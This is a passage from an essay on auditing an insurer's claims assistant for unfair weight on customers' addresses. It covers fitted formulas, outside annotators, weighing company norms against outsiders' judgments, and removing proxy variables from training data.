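Weller and Barkett's method would help here, since a formula fitted to the handlers' decisions should give the customer's address a noticeable weight. They call this use an audit, as opposed to calibrating a model to match a policy everybody accepts. The company couldn't rely on asking its assistant which factors matter instead. In the credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the models' decisions gave it less weight than the formula did.

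But we can't tell from a weight alone whether it is justified. The houses in that part of town might have old lead pipes that often leak slowly. Weller and Barkett say a company could hold its model to its past practice, its stated ethical commitments or current regulation, but these standards can conflict. Here, the handlers' practice might contradict the company's promise to treat customers equally.

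Outside annotators are useful at this point because they haven't learned the insurer's habits, and they can provide evidence about its judgment without having to reproduce it. The insurer could show them pairs of claims that are identical except for the address. If the outsiders treat the two claims alike and the insurer's own handlers don't, the insurer needs to explain the difference.

Outsiders may disagree with the company because its norm is bad or because it has a legitimate difference in judgment, and the disagreement looks the same in both cases. On water damage, the company was entitled to require answer B even though 80% of outsiders preferred A. Suppose outsiders and handlers disagree on 100 cases, of which 10 involve a bad norm and 90 reflect the company's reasonable caution. Training the assistant on the outsiders' labels would correct the 10 but also override the 90. Ignoring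 the outsiders would preserve the company's judgment in all 100, including the 10 where it is wrong. The complaints panel could instead review every case, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

The panel could also give the outsiders the company's reason and ask them again. Many would probably accept answer B once they learned that the policy covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak. They are less likely to accept "we've always asked people from there for more proof". The insurer should ask whether a fair company could act this way rather than which answer the outsiders would prefer to receive, because customers may understand the case for caution and still want a quick answer.

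This check can fail because outsiders may share the handlers' prejudice, particularly if they live in the same country and read the same newspapers. They may also object to a sound practice because they don't know the field. The company would learn more by asking different people about different parts of the question. A handler from a rival insurer can say whether old pipes justify the extra proof, and residents of the area can describe what it is like to be asked for it.

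If the panel decides the practice was wrong, the insurer has to correct its training data as well as its handbook. Deleting the addresses won't be enough if the files also name the local branch or the plumber, because a model can infer the area from those.
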